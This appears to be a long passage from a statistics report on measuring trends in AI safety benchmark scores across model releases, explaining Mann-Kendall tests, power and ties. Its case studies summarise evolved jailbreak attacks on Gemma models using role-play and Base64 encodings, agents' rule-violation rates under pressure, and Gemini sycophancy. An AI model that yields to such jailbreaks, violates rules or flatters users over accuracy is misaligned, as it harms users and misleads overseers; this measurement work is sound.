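*AIR-BENCH Live* scores 14 models at one point in time. Each model receives 2,680 prompts, and the tables give scores to two decimal places without error bars. If all the prompts were independent, the standard error of a score would be at most 0.01. But each of the 335 risks has eight prompts, a basic request and one with an appeal to authority, each in four languages. A correlation of 0.5 within these groups would raise the standard error to about 0.02. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie at 0.60, and Gemini 2.5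 Flash and Llama 3 8B tie at 0.53. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie at 1.00, but their scores measure moderation filters, which blocked every prompt before it reached either model.

The prompts in this benchmark are meant to change as laws and models do. *AIR-BENCH Live* measured the effect of the first update by scoring the models on both the 2024 prompts and the new English ones with the same grader. The new prompts lowered scores by 6 points on average, three times the step in the invented series, but the drop varied by model. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 while Grok 4.3 fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, which reversed their order. DeepSeek V3.2 led the older DeepSeek R1 by 10 points on the 2024 prompts but by only 4 on the new ones. An update in the middle of a release series could therefore change both the level of the scores and the size of the steps between releases.

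### Nine agents and their predecessors

Studies designed to compare generations avoid this problem by running old and new models on the same test. Li and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the noise for their nine pairs of agents. They drew 40 scenarios at random from the benchmark's 40, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change in the violation rate, repeating this 10,000 times. Each draw used the same scenarios for both models and kept the two wordings of a scenario together, so the comparison is paired and accounts for related questions. Dividing the width of each 95 percent interval by 3.92 gives the approximate standard error.

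| Product line | Violation rate, old to new | Step | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% to 62.8% | +22.8 points | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% to 21.2% | +14.9 points | 5.4 |
| Qwen, small models | 39.2% to 43.8% | +4.5 points | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% to 33.8% | +1.2 points | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% to 0.0% | −1.3 points | 1.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% to 25.0% | −5.4 points | 7.5 |
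| Minimax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% to 35.9% | −6.6 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen, large models | 35.4% to 28.8% | −6.7 points | 8.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% to 43.8% | −11.8 points | 7.2 |

The median step, ignoring direction, is 6.6 points, and the median standard error is 6.7. The step in a typical pair is therefore about as large as the noise and about half the resolution of 13 points. Resolving a step of 6.6 points would take about four times as many scenarios.

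The increase for Grok has much stronger support than the one for GPT, the other resolved step. With nine comparisons, an analyst can keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 percent by dividing the significance threshold by nine, which requires a step of about 2.8 standard errors. Grok's step is 3.8 standard errors and GPT's is 2.7. The grading also differed slightly because no model could grade its own runs. The newest GPT and Grok each had three graders, while their predecessors had four. According to Li and colleagues, including the self-assigned grades would have cleared three of each new model's runs. That would cut each increase by about 4 points. Grok's would still be large, but GPT's would fall to 11 points, barely two standard errors.

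The results also depend on the measure. The violation rate changes only when severity crosses the threshold of 3, whereas mean severity uses the whole scale. Li and colleagues found that mean severity fell in seven of the nine pairs. Three of those falls (for GLM, Minimax and Gemini) were resolved improvements in safety, and Grok's increase was the only resolved decline. By violation rate, the same runs showed two resolved declines and no resolved improvement. GLM's mean severity, for example, fell from 1.96 to 0.92, although its violation rate barely moved.

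Some of these pairs also skip releases. The GPT pair leaves out GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the Claude pair leaves out Opus 4.6. A change across such a gap could have happened at any of the releases in between, or could be the net result of a rise and a fall.

### Four generations of Gemma

The series in Mitra's study of Google's open models has four releases. A search program started from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and combined them with strategies such as role-play and encodings such as Base64. It varied these attacks over 200 rounds and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rate is the share of the kept attacks that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a small language model. The program ran three times against each model, with a different random seed each time. The study also tested each model once on the 400 original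 requests.

| Measure | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks: harmful answers | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |
| Evolved attacks: all non-refusals | 59.4% ± 3.0 | 45.5% ± 7.2 | 68.7% ± 5.7 | 33.9% ± 1.8 |
| Original requests: harmful answers | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the three searches. Dividing them by √3 gives the standard error of each average, which is 6.1 points for Gemma 2, 0.8 for Gemma 3 and 2.4 for Gemma 4. The standard error is 6.2 points for the 14.7-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and 2.5 for the 21.3-point fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. But the threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low here, because three searches give only a rough estimate of the spread. A t-test, which allows for this but assumes normally distributed results, gives p-values of about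 0.14 for the rise and 0.01 for the fall.

Mitra avoids that assumption by using a permutation test. All three searches against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, two of which completely separate the high results from the low ones. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however far apart the models are, so the current version of the study makes no claim of statistical significance. The p-values of about 0.03 in the first version came from a programming error.

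The single run with the original requests is more informative about the steps than the three searches. If we treat the 400 requests as independent, the rise from 5.2 to 11.3 percent and the fall from 11.3 to 4.6 percent each have a standard error of 1.9 points, so both steps exceed three standard errors. This result applies to plain harmful requests, not to attacks by a determined attacker. It also depends on the grader. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers to evolved attacks that the grader had labeled harmful, it classified only 34 as harmful. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the series, so the steps may partly reflect size.

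The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer was useless to an attacker. That definition ranks the generations in the same order as the second version's definition, but gives rates two to three times as high. Comparing Gemma 3's score from the first version with Gemma 4's from the second would show a fall from 69 to 12 percent, or 57 points, when the fall is about 21 points under the new definition and 35 under the old one.

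### Three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in eight Google Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The test has 350 prompts in seven categories, such as claims based on false premises and demands for praise. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no added instructions, a short instruction to challenge false premises, and a longer procedure for checking facts. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded the answers from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement), voting three times on each.

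Without added instructions, the average was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for generation 2.5 and 2.01 for generation 3.0. Keough's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.05 for each step, so the rise of 0.74 and the fall of 0.63 are both more than ten times their standard errors. The intervals assume that all responses are independent, although two or three models in each generation answered the same prompts. But both steps would still be clear if the true errors were twice as large. Across all conditions, the difference between the first and last generations was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 after adjustment for three comparisons).

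The mix of models also changes between generations. Generation 2.0 has no Pro model and generation 3.0 has no Flash-Lite, the smallest type, so only Flash appears in all three. Averaged over the three conditions, Flash scored 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53, a rise of 0.28 and then a fall of 0.18. With roughly 1,050 responses per model and a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of each Flash step is about 0.04, so the rise and fall hold within a single product line. Both steps are smaller than the corresponding steps in the generation averages, which are 0.40 and 0.35.

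The grader is a weaker point, because it was one of the eight models. The grading software could also switch to another model when it reached a usage limit, and it did not record which model graded which answer. As a check, Keough had DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, regrade some of the answers. In the batch that covered all generations, DeepSeek's scores were lower by 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points for generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The difference between the graders therefore varied by only 0.06 points, which is far too little to explain the jump in generation 2.5 but about half of the gap between generations 2.0 and 3.0.

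Instructions had a larger effect than either change of generation. Across all eight models, the short instruction lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16. As with Claude Sonnet 5 on claude.ai, scores with and without a system prompt do not belong in the same series.

### Steps and noise compared

None of these series has more than four comparable releases. Longer ones are rare, though a later section covers an audit of open models with twelve checkpoints. The ratio of noise to step size varies much more across the series than their length does. Anthropic's large test of harmful requests can detect changes of less than one point, while the 40 agent scenarios are too few to detect most changes below 13 points. The standard errors in the table refer to steps, except for AIR-BENCH Live, which has none. Most are calculated from published intervals, spreads or sample sizes, and they exclude grader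 errors.

| Series | Comparable releases | Typical step | Standard error | Changes in the test or the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, single harmful requests | 2 in each of two product lines | 1 point | 0.1–0.3 points | Test updated between cards |
| UK AI Security Institute, time to jailbreak | 2 | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Unknown | Different attack on each system |
| AIR-BENCH Live | 1 (14 models at one time) | None | 1–2 points per score | New prompts 6 points harder on average |
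| Agents under pressure, violation rate | 2 in each of nine product lines | 6.6 points | 6.7 points | One grader fewer for some new models |
| Gemma, evolved attacks | 4 | 14.7 points | 2.5–6.5 points | Success redefined between versions of the study |
| Gemma, original requests | 4 | 6.1 points | 1.6–1.9 points | Same requests, but larger models |
| Gemini, sycophancy | 3 | 0.7 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.05 | Different mix of models in each generation |

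## How does the Mann-Kendall test work, and what can it show with a handful of releases?

The Mann-Kendall test needs at least five releases to show a significant trend at the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, and with exactly five, the scores must rise every time or fall every time. None of the published series above has more than four comparable releases, so even an unbroken run of improvements in one of them would not be significant.

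### Origins

In 1938 Maurice Kendall published a measure of how well two rankings agree, now known as Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Mann (1945), in *Nonparametric Tests Against Trend*, applied the idea to a series of measurements by comparing their order by date with their order by size. The two orders tend to agree if later measurements tend to be higher.

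The test has been used mainly in hydrology and environmental monitoring. Hirsch, Slack and Smith (1981), in *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*, needed a way to search the US Geological Survey's many river records for trends. Ordinary regression works poorly on such records because they vary with the seasons, contain a few extremely high values and have missing months. A rank test tolerates outliers and gaps. To handle the seasons, Hirsch, Slack and Smith compared each month only with the same month in other years. They found a decline, with a p-value of 0.007, in 80 monthly phosphorus readings taken from the Klamath River in California between 1972 and 1979.

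They regarded the method as exploratory. It picks out monitoring stations where something seems to have changed, and an analyst then investigates when and why. USGS investigators later applied such tests to a very large number of stream and atmospheric records. Those records typically had dozens of measurements, while a series of model releases has a handful.

### Calculating S

The analyst lists the n scores in order of release, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates:

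S = Σ sgn(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over all pairs in which release j came after release i

The function sgn is 1 if the later score is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. S is therefore the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs. With n releases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and dividing S by that number gives Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

Comparing each release in the invented series with every later one gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs. The later release scores higher in every pair, so S is 10 and tau is 1.

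Gilbert's 1987 textbook, *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, uses the sequence 10, 15, 14, 20 as an example. Five of its six pairs rise and one falls (from 15 to 14), so S is 5 − 1 = 4.

### The exact p-value

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the observed scores was equally likely. (A later section examines when that assumption is reasonable.) Five different scores can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and S is 10 in only one of them and −10 in only one other. The two-sided exact p-value for the invented series is therefore 2/120, or about 0.017.

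| S with five releases | Orderings that give it | Two-sided exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 22 | 1 |

Negative values have the same counts and p-values as the corresponding positive ones.

These counts can be found by adding the releases one at a time, without listing all 120 orderings. The fifth release forms a falling pair with each earlier release it scores below, so it adds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 falling pairs. Under the null hypothesis these five outcomes are equally likely, whatever order the first four are in. In the same way, the fourth release adds 0 to 3 falling pairs with equal probability, the third 0 to 2, and the second 0 or 1. The total number of falling pairs is the sum of these four independent random numbers, and S is 10 minus twice that total.

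Since each additional falling pair lowers S by two, only a few p-values are possible. With five releases, no possible p-value lies between 0.017 and 0.083, so an analyst who declares a trend at 0.05 or below has a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, not 5 percent.

### The normal approximation

For long series, most analysts replace the exact count with a normal distribution, which requires the variance of S. This follows from the same argument. A random number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j − 1 has a variance of (j² − 1)/12. Each falling pair changes S by two, which multiplies the variance by four, and adding up the contributions of all the releases gives:

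Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18

For five releases this is 16.7, and the standard deviation is its square root, 4.08. (Equal scores reduce the variance, as the next section explains.)

The analyst moves S one unit closer to zero before dividing by the standard deviation. This continuity correction accounts for S changing in steps of two while the normal curve is continuous. For the invented series, (10 − 1)/4.08 is 2.20, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.028.

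Leaving out the continuity correction can change whether a result is statistically significant. For four releases in perfect order, S is 6 and its standard deviation is 2.94. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.042, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. With it, the p-value is 0.089, close to the exact value of 0.083.

Even the corrected approximation is least accurate for the most extreme values of S, and in a short series only those values can be significant. For five releases in perfect order, it gives a p-value of 0.028, while the exact value is 0.017. Both are below 0.05, but if an analyst tests two benchmarks and halves the threshold to 0.025 to allow for that, only the exact p-value is significant. For six releases in perfect order, the approximation gives 0.0085, about three times the exact value of 0.0028.

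Guides differ on when the approximation becomes good enough. Hirsch and colleagues call it excellent at ten measurements if the analyst uses the correction. Gilbert recommends exact tables for up to 40 measurements but notes that Kendall considered the approximation sufficient at ten if there are few ties. At ten, the two methods nearly agree. An S of 23 has an exact p-value of 0.047 and an approximate one of 0.049. For release series, the exact count is the better choice because it is easy to calculate.

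### The smallest possible p-value

The evidence for a rise is strongest when every score is higher than the one before, which happens in only one of the n! possible orderings of n scores (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). A two-sided test also counts the perfectly falling order, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/n!.

| Releases | Smallest two-sided p-value | S needed for p ≤ 0.05 | Falling pairs allowed |
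|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Impossible | – |
| 4 | 0.083 | Impossible | – |
| 5 | 0.017 | 10 out of 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 13 out of 15 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 15 out of 21 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 18 out of 28 | 5 |

These limits depend only on the number of releases. If an evaluator sent each of four models a million prompts and the refusal rates rose from 10 to 30, 60 and 95 percent, the evaluator could be certain that each model refused more often than the last. The p-value would still be 0.083, because four models would fall in perfect order, rising or falling, one time in twelve even if release order had nothing to do with safety.

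A one-sided test halves the p-values, so four releases in perfect order give a p-value of 0.042. This may be why *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives four measurements as the minimum. But anyone who also wants to detect a decline needs the two-sided p-value.

In an example from Gilbert's textbook, five measurements from a monitoring station give an S of 8, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.083. Gilbert does not declare a trend but recommends watching the station carefully, because more data might confirm one. The same advice is sensible for a developer with five releases and one pair out of order.

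One more release can strengthen or overturn the result. Suppose a sixth model, F, joins the invented series. If F scores above 78 percent, the p-value falls from 0.017 to 0.003. If F scores 77 percent, below only E, S is 13 and the p-value stays at 0.017. If F scores 75 percent, below both D and E, S is 11 and the p-value rises to 0.056. That 3-point drop from E to F is about one standard error of a step, so noise alone could easily produce it.

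### How noise scrambles the order

Perfect order is a demanding requirement when the scores are noisy. Suppose the true scores rise by the same step each time, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error. Two releases that are k places apart then appear in the right order with probability:

Φ( k × step / (√2 × standard error) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and √2 appears because both scores contain error.

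In the invented series, the step and the standard error are both about 2 points, so neighbouring releases are in the right order 76 percent of the time, releases two places apart 92 percent, three places apart 98 percent and four places apart 99.8 percent. A pair with probability p of being in the right order adds 2p − 1 to S on average. The four neighbouring pairs therefore add 0.52 each, the three pairs two places apart 0.84 each, the two pairs three places apart 0.97 each, and the one pair four places apart almost 1. The expected value of S is 7.5, well short of the 10 required.

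If the true refusal rates were 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 percent, integrating over the errors gives a probability of about 25 percent that all five releases score in order. That probability is the test's power here, so about three in four repeats of the whole evaluation would fail to establish a trend. The invented series has a p-value of 0.017 because its scores happen to be in perfect order, which would be fairly lucky even with a real trend.

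With five releases, Mann-Kendall performs much worse than its reputation suggests. Hirsch and colleagues cite an efficiency of 0.98 relative to regression when the noise is normal, meaning that regression needs about 98 measurements to match the power of Mann-Kendall with 100. But that figure applies to very long series. With five releases and a step equal to the standard error, the usual regression test has a power of about 57 percent, more than twice that of Mann-Kendall. Regression does better partly because it uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and partly because Mann-Kendall has to operate at a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, since the next available rate, 8.3 percent, is too high.

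Better measurement helps considerably. If all the models answer the same prompts, the formula uses the paired standard error of the step instead of √2 times the standard error of a score. The table below applies the formula to the errors calculated earlier for 500 prompts, assuming true steps of 2 points and the same error for every step.

| How the evaluator measures the models | Standard error of a step | Neighbours in the right order | All five in order |
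|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 2.8 points | 76% | 25% |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 1.8 points | 87% | 53% |
| Same prompts in families of five, five answers each | 1.3 points | 94% | 76% |
| As above, with error from the grader's instructions | 1.6 points | 89% | 61% |

For 80 percent power with independent measurements, the true step must be about 2.3 times the standard error of a score, or 4.6 points in the invented series. These calculations are also optimistic because they assume equal steps. If two successive models are equally safe, noise will put their scores out of order half the time, so the chance of perfect order cannot exceed 50 percent however large the other steps are.

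Additional releases help even more than better measurement, because the test can then reach significance even if some later releases score below earlier ones. If the step equals the standard error, the expected S for six releases is 11.9, below the required 13, and the power is roughly one half. For seven releases, the expected S is 17.2, above the required 15, and the power is more than 80 percent. A developer that makes two comparable releases a year would take about three years to produce seven.

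### Published power simulations

Simulations of the test usually use longer series. Nikolakopoulos, Cator and Janssen (2023), in *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty*, generated series of 20 and 30 measurements with a true rise of one unit per measurement, added normal noise, and tested each series at the two-sided 0.05 level. The table gives their results for the ordinary test.

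| Measurements | Noise of 10 units | Noise of 15 units | Noise of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 33% | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 83% | 59% |

With no trend in the data, the false-alarm rate was 4.7 percent for 20 measurements and 4.9 percent for 30, so the normal approximation worked well at these lengths. Uniform noise, in which all values within a range are equally likely, made little difference. With uniform noise, power was 59 percent for 20 measurements and 10 units of noise.

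The simulated steps were between a twentieth and a tenth of the noise. Over 20 measurements, a step of one tenth produces a total rise of 1.9 times the noise, which the test detected 63 percent of the time. The invented series rises by four times its standard error, but the test would detect such a trend only 25 percent of the time. Twenty measurements contain 190 pairs, so many pairs can be out of order without hiding the overall direction.

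F. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends*, simulated 1,000 series for each combination of slope and noise, with series lengths from 50 to 400 measurements. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and slopes from 0.001 to 0.1 per measurement, the test detected about 40 percent of trends with 50 measurements, 60 percent with 100, 80 percent with 200 and 98 percent with 400. These averages depend heavily on the chosen range of slopes, as the researchers acknowledge, so they don't indicate the test's power to detect any particular trend.

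They advise hydrologists to collect more data or relax the threshold slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. Relaxing the threshold has a large effect on a release series. At 0.10, five releases with one falling pair would count as a trend, and so would four in perfect order, because both have a p-value of 0.083. With five releases and a step equal to the standard error, power would rise from 25 to 66 percent, but the false-alarm rate would also rise, from 1.7 to 8.3 percent. The analyst should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the scores.

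An evaluator can run the same kind of simulation for a particular series. The software PNNL describes starts by creating 1,000 artificial series of four measurements each, with the trend the user wants to detect and the expected amount of noise. It runs the test on each series and counts the detections, then changes the number of measurements until the power matches the target. For a handful of releases, the simulation should use exact p-values.

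### The Theil-Sen slope

S indicates direction but not speed. The usual companion estimate is the Theil-Sen slope, which Henri Theil proposed in 1950 and Pranab Sen developed in 1968. For every pair of releases, the analyst divides the difference between the scores by the number of releases between them, then takes the median of the results:

slope = median of (xⱼ − xᵢ)/(j − i) over all pairs in which j came after i

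In the invented series, each release scores 2 points higher than the one before, so all ten pairwise slopes equal 2 and the estimate is 2 points per release. To get a rate per month, the analyst divides each score difference by the months between the two releases. If the five models came out in months 0, 4, 6, 12 and 16, the ten slopes would range from 0.33 to 1 point per month, with a median of 0.5.

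The Theil-Sen slope is a median, so one unusual score has little effect on it. In the earlier example of 70, 74, 78, 84 and 77 percent, the newest model scores 7 points worse than its predecessor. The ten pairwise slopes run from −7 to 6, and their median is 4 points per release, whereas a regression line has a slope of only 2.4. If the last score was a grading error, 4 is the better estimate. If the newest model really is less safe, the Theil-Sen slope hides the drop, which is the most important fact in the series.

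In simulations by Hirsch and colleagues, a seasonal version of this estimate was considerably more precise than regression when the data were strongly skewed and moderately less precise when the data were normal. Refusal rates from large tests have roughly normal errors, so the estimate's main benefit there is protection against an occasional bad measurement.

The slope's confidence interval contains every value b that the Mann-Kendall test does not reject as the true slope. To test a value, the analyst subtracts a trend of b points per release from the scores and runs the test on what is left. With five releases, the range from the smallest to the largest of the ten pairwise slopes is a 98.3 percent confidence interval, and dropping one slope at each end reduces the confidence to 91.7 percent. For the series that ends in a drop, these intervals are −7 to 6 and −0.5 to 5 points per release,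 so even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Gilbert gives a simpler formula, based on the normal approximation, for series of ten or more.

The method fails on the invented series, however. It estimates uncertainty from the scatter of the scores around the trend, and this series has none. All ten slopes are equal, so the interval shrinks to exactly 2 points per release, as if the slope were known perfectly. The standard errors of the scores give a more realistic interval. If each is 2 points, the slope of a regression line has a standard error of about 0.6, and the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points per release.

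### Use on AI data

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) applied the test to the number of medical papers about language models in each quarter from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. That series has 14 values, more than any of the release series above, and rises from 52 to 2,346 papers, so its direction is hardly in doubt. The paper's main estimate of growth came from a regression model for counts.

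The studies of safety scores described earlier used other methods, such as the bootstrap and permutation tests. Mann-Kendall is easy to apply to the published averages but shows little. Evolved attacks on the four Gemma generations succeeded 21.3, 19.0, 33.7 and 12.3 percent of the time. Two pairs rise and four fall, so S is −2 and the exact p-value is 0.75. The sycophancy averages for three Gemini generations were 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01. Two pairs rise and one falls, so S is 1, the smallest absolute value possible with three different scores, and the p-value is 1. Both Gemini steps are more than ten times their standard errors, but they go in opposite directions, and the test measures only whether scores tend to move one way.

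## What happens to the test when scores are exactly equal?

Suppose releases B and C in the invented series had both refused 72 percent of the prompts, making the scores 70, 72, 72, 76 and 78. The scores would still never fall, but the two-sided p-value would double from 0.017 to 0.033. If D and E had also tied, the p-value would be 0.067 and the trend would no longer be significant. Five releases provide only ten comparisons, and each tie removes one.

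### How equal scores arise

Models often tie at the highest or lowest possible score, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did with perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live. Two models that each give a harmful answer to one request in a thousand will both score 100 percent on a 500-prompt benchmark about 37 percent of the time. Chemical instruments have a similar limitation. *How to Analyze Censored Concentration Data Using Modern Statistical Methods* (McNair, Frobish and colleagues, 2026) explains that an instrument's response flattens at very low and very high concentrations, so laboratories set a lower and an upper limit on the values they will report. A chemist can often dilute or concentrate the sample and measure again, but a safety evaluator who switches to harder prompts has to retest the older models too.

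Rounding also creates ties. On a 500-prompt test, any count from 358 to 362 refusals rounds to 72 percent. Two equally safe models with refusal rates near 70 percent will refuse the same number of prompts about 3 percent of the time, but their scores will match after rounding to the nearest percent about 14 percent of the time.

Small tests have few possible scores, so ties are common. A test with 20 runs has only 21 possible scores, and two agents that each misbehave in 5 percent of runs will tie 31 percent of the time. On a five-level grading scale, at least two of the first six releases must tie.

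Finally, a developer may report only that a rate is below or above some limit, such as "under 1 percent". Two releases reported this way look tied, although their true rates may be far apart.

Releases can also tie in time if a developer publishes two models on the same day. Helsel and Hirsch (2002), in the US Geological Survey manual *Statistical Methods in Water Resources*, count such a pair as zero, just like a pair of equal measurements. With five releases, two of them on the same day, the smallest possible p-value is again 0.033.

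### The tie-corrected variance

The formula for S already covers ties, because sgn is 0 for equal scores. The variance needs a correction. If t is the number of releases that share a score, then:

Var(S) = [ n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σ t(t − 1)(2t + 5) ] / 18

The sum has one term for each group of tied releases, and each term is the formula for the whole series with t in place of n. If an analyst broke the ties at random, S would be the sum of two independent parts, one from comparisons between releases with different scores and one from comparisons within the tied groups. Scoring ties as zero removes the second part and therefore its variance.

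For five releases, one tied pair lowers the variance from 16.7 to 15.7, and two tied pairs lower it to 14.7. Three releases with the same score lower it to 13.

Ties therefore lower the largest possible S, which makes significance harder to reach, but they also lower the variance of S, which makes any given S more unusual. For example, six releases with no ties and two falling pairs have an S of 11 and an exact p-value of 0.056, while six releases with two tied pairs and one falling pair have the same S but an exact p-value of 0.044.

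A tied pair adds nothing to S, and ties also reduce the standard deviation of S. When the scores never fall, the loss in S outweighs the smaller standard deviation. For five releases, the largest possible S is 2.45 standard deviations from zero without ties, 2.27 with one tied pair and 2.09 with two.

A few ties hardly matter in a long series. Helsel and Hirsch give an example with 17 water-quality measurements, in which five values are tied below the detection limit, three are tied at 2, and two other pairs are tied. The 15 tied comparisons, out of 136, lower the standard deviation of S only from 24.3 to 23.8, which Helsel and Hirsch call "a rather small loss of information".

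### Exact p-values

The exact test works as before, except that swapping two equal scores does not produce a new ordering. Five releases have 60 orderings instead of 120 if one pair is tied, and 30 if two pairs are tied. The smallest two-sided p-value is still 2 divided by the number of orderings.

| Scores in order of release | Orderings | S | Exact p-value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
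| 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 | 120 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| 70, 72, 72, 76, 78 | 60 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| 70, 72, 72, 78, 78 | 30 | 8 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 70, 72, 78, 78, 78 | 20 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 70, 70, 78, 78, 78 | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 70, 78, 78, 78, 78 | 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With the corrected variance and the continuity correction, the approximation gives p-values that are too large when there are no ties and too small when there are many. An analyst therefore can't assume that it is conservative.

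Five releases with one tied pair can still show a significant trend if no score falls. If there is also one falling pair, the p-value is 0.13. With six releases, one tied pair and one falling pair give a p-value of 0.028, so the trend is still significant.

With only four releases, a single tied pair prevents even a one-sided test from reaching significance at the 0.05 level. If the scores are otherwise in perfect order, the tie doubles the p-value from 0.042 to 0.083.

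Printed tables can give the wrong p-value because they usually assume no ties. Without ties, S for five releases is always even, so the tables have no entry for 9. Under the PNNL guide's rule, users take the next value farther from zero, which turns 9 into 10 and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.017, half the correct value. For four releases with one tied pair, the rule turns an S of 5 into 6, and the one-sided p-value comes out as 0.042 instead of 0.083. The analyst would then declare a trend that the exact test does not support. Using the next value closer to zero would be safer, but counting the orderings is easy enough that tables are unnecessary.

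### Zero, a coin toss or a missing comparison

An analyst can score a tie as zero, break it at random, or treat the comparison as missing. The choice depends on whether the tied models are really equal or the test failed to separate them.

Kursa (2020), in *Kendall transformation*, illustrates the difference with rainfall. Two days without rain are truly equal, but two days with nearly the same rainfall may look equal because the gauge is too coarse. For ties of the second kind, Kursa recommends breaking the tie at random or treating the comparison as missing. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, find the same two meanings in work on rankings. In sport, two athletes who tie for second place share it, whereas statisticians have usually assumed that a true order exists and that a tie means they don't know it.

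What a tie between safety scores means depends on the claim. Two models that refuse all 500 prompts are equal on those prompts, but they are unlikely to refuse harmful requests in general at exactly the same rate. If the claim is about that general rate, nearly every tie is a difference that the prompts failed to detect.

Breaking ties at random works badly in a short series. With scores of 70, 72, 72, 76 and 78, a coin toss puts the tied releases in either rising order, for an S of 10 and a p-value of 0.017, or falling order, for an S of 8 and a p-value of 0.083. The false-alarm rate is still correct over many series, but whether this one shows a trend depends on the coin toss. Scoring the tie as zero gives an S of 9, the average of the two outcomes, without adding noise.

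Breaking ties by a fixed rule is worse. Corsi and Urbano found that search-engine rankings look too similar if the software sorts tied documents by identification number, because those documents then have the same order in every ranking. The equivalent mistake in a release series is to let software rank equal scores in the order they appear. Each tie would then count as a rise, and a series of 98, 100, 100, 100 and 100 percent would have a p-value of 0.017 instead of 0.40.

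Treating the comparison as missing gives the same S as scoring it zero. The exact p-value is also the same, because the missing comparison drops out of every possible ordering. Only the measure of the trend's strength changes, because the analyst divides S by fewer pairs. The analyst should leave out only the comparison, not the release. Dropping release C from the example would leave four releases in perfect order, with a p-value of 0.083.

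For most ties in a release series, the best choice is to score them as zero and calculate the exact p-value. Any further steps depend on what caused the tie.

| Source of the tie | Is the order of the models known? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Identical results at a ceiling or floor | Equal on this test, unknown beyond it | Score as zero; retest all the models on harder prompts |
| Rounding | Known to the evaluator but not to the reader | Use the original counts; if they are unavailable, score as zero |
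| Few questions | Equal on this test, unknown beyond it | Score as zero; use more questions or a finer measure |
| Results below or above the same limit | Perhaps known to the evaluator | Use the original counts; if they are unavailable, score as zero |

If rounding has hidden the order of tied scores, the analyst can also calculate the p-value for each way of breaking the ties. In the example, it ranges from 0.017 to 0.083, so the unrounded scores could either strengthen the result or remove its significance. However, recovering the original counts does not make a tiny difference meaningful. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues instead count small differences as ties. The next section covers this approach, which needs a different variance formula.

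### Tau-a and tau-b on a saturated benchmark

Kendall's tau, which expresses S as a number between −1 and 1, has several versions that differ only when there are ties. Let N be the number of pairs and T the number of pairs with equal scores. If no two models came out on the same day:

tau-a = S / N

tau-b = S / √( N(N − T) )

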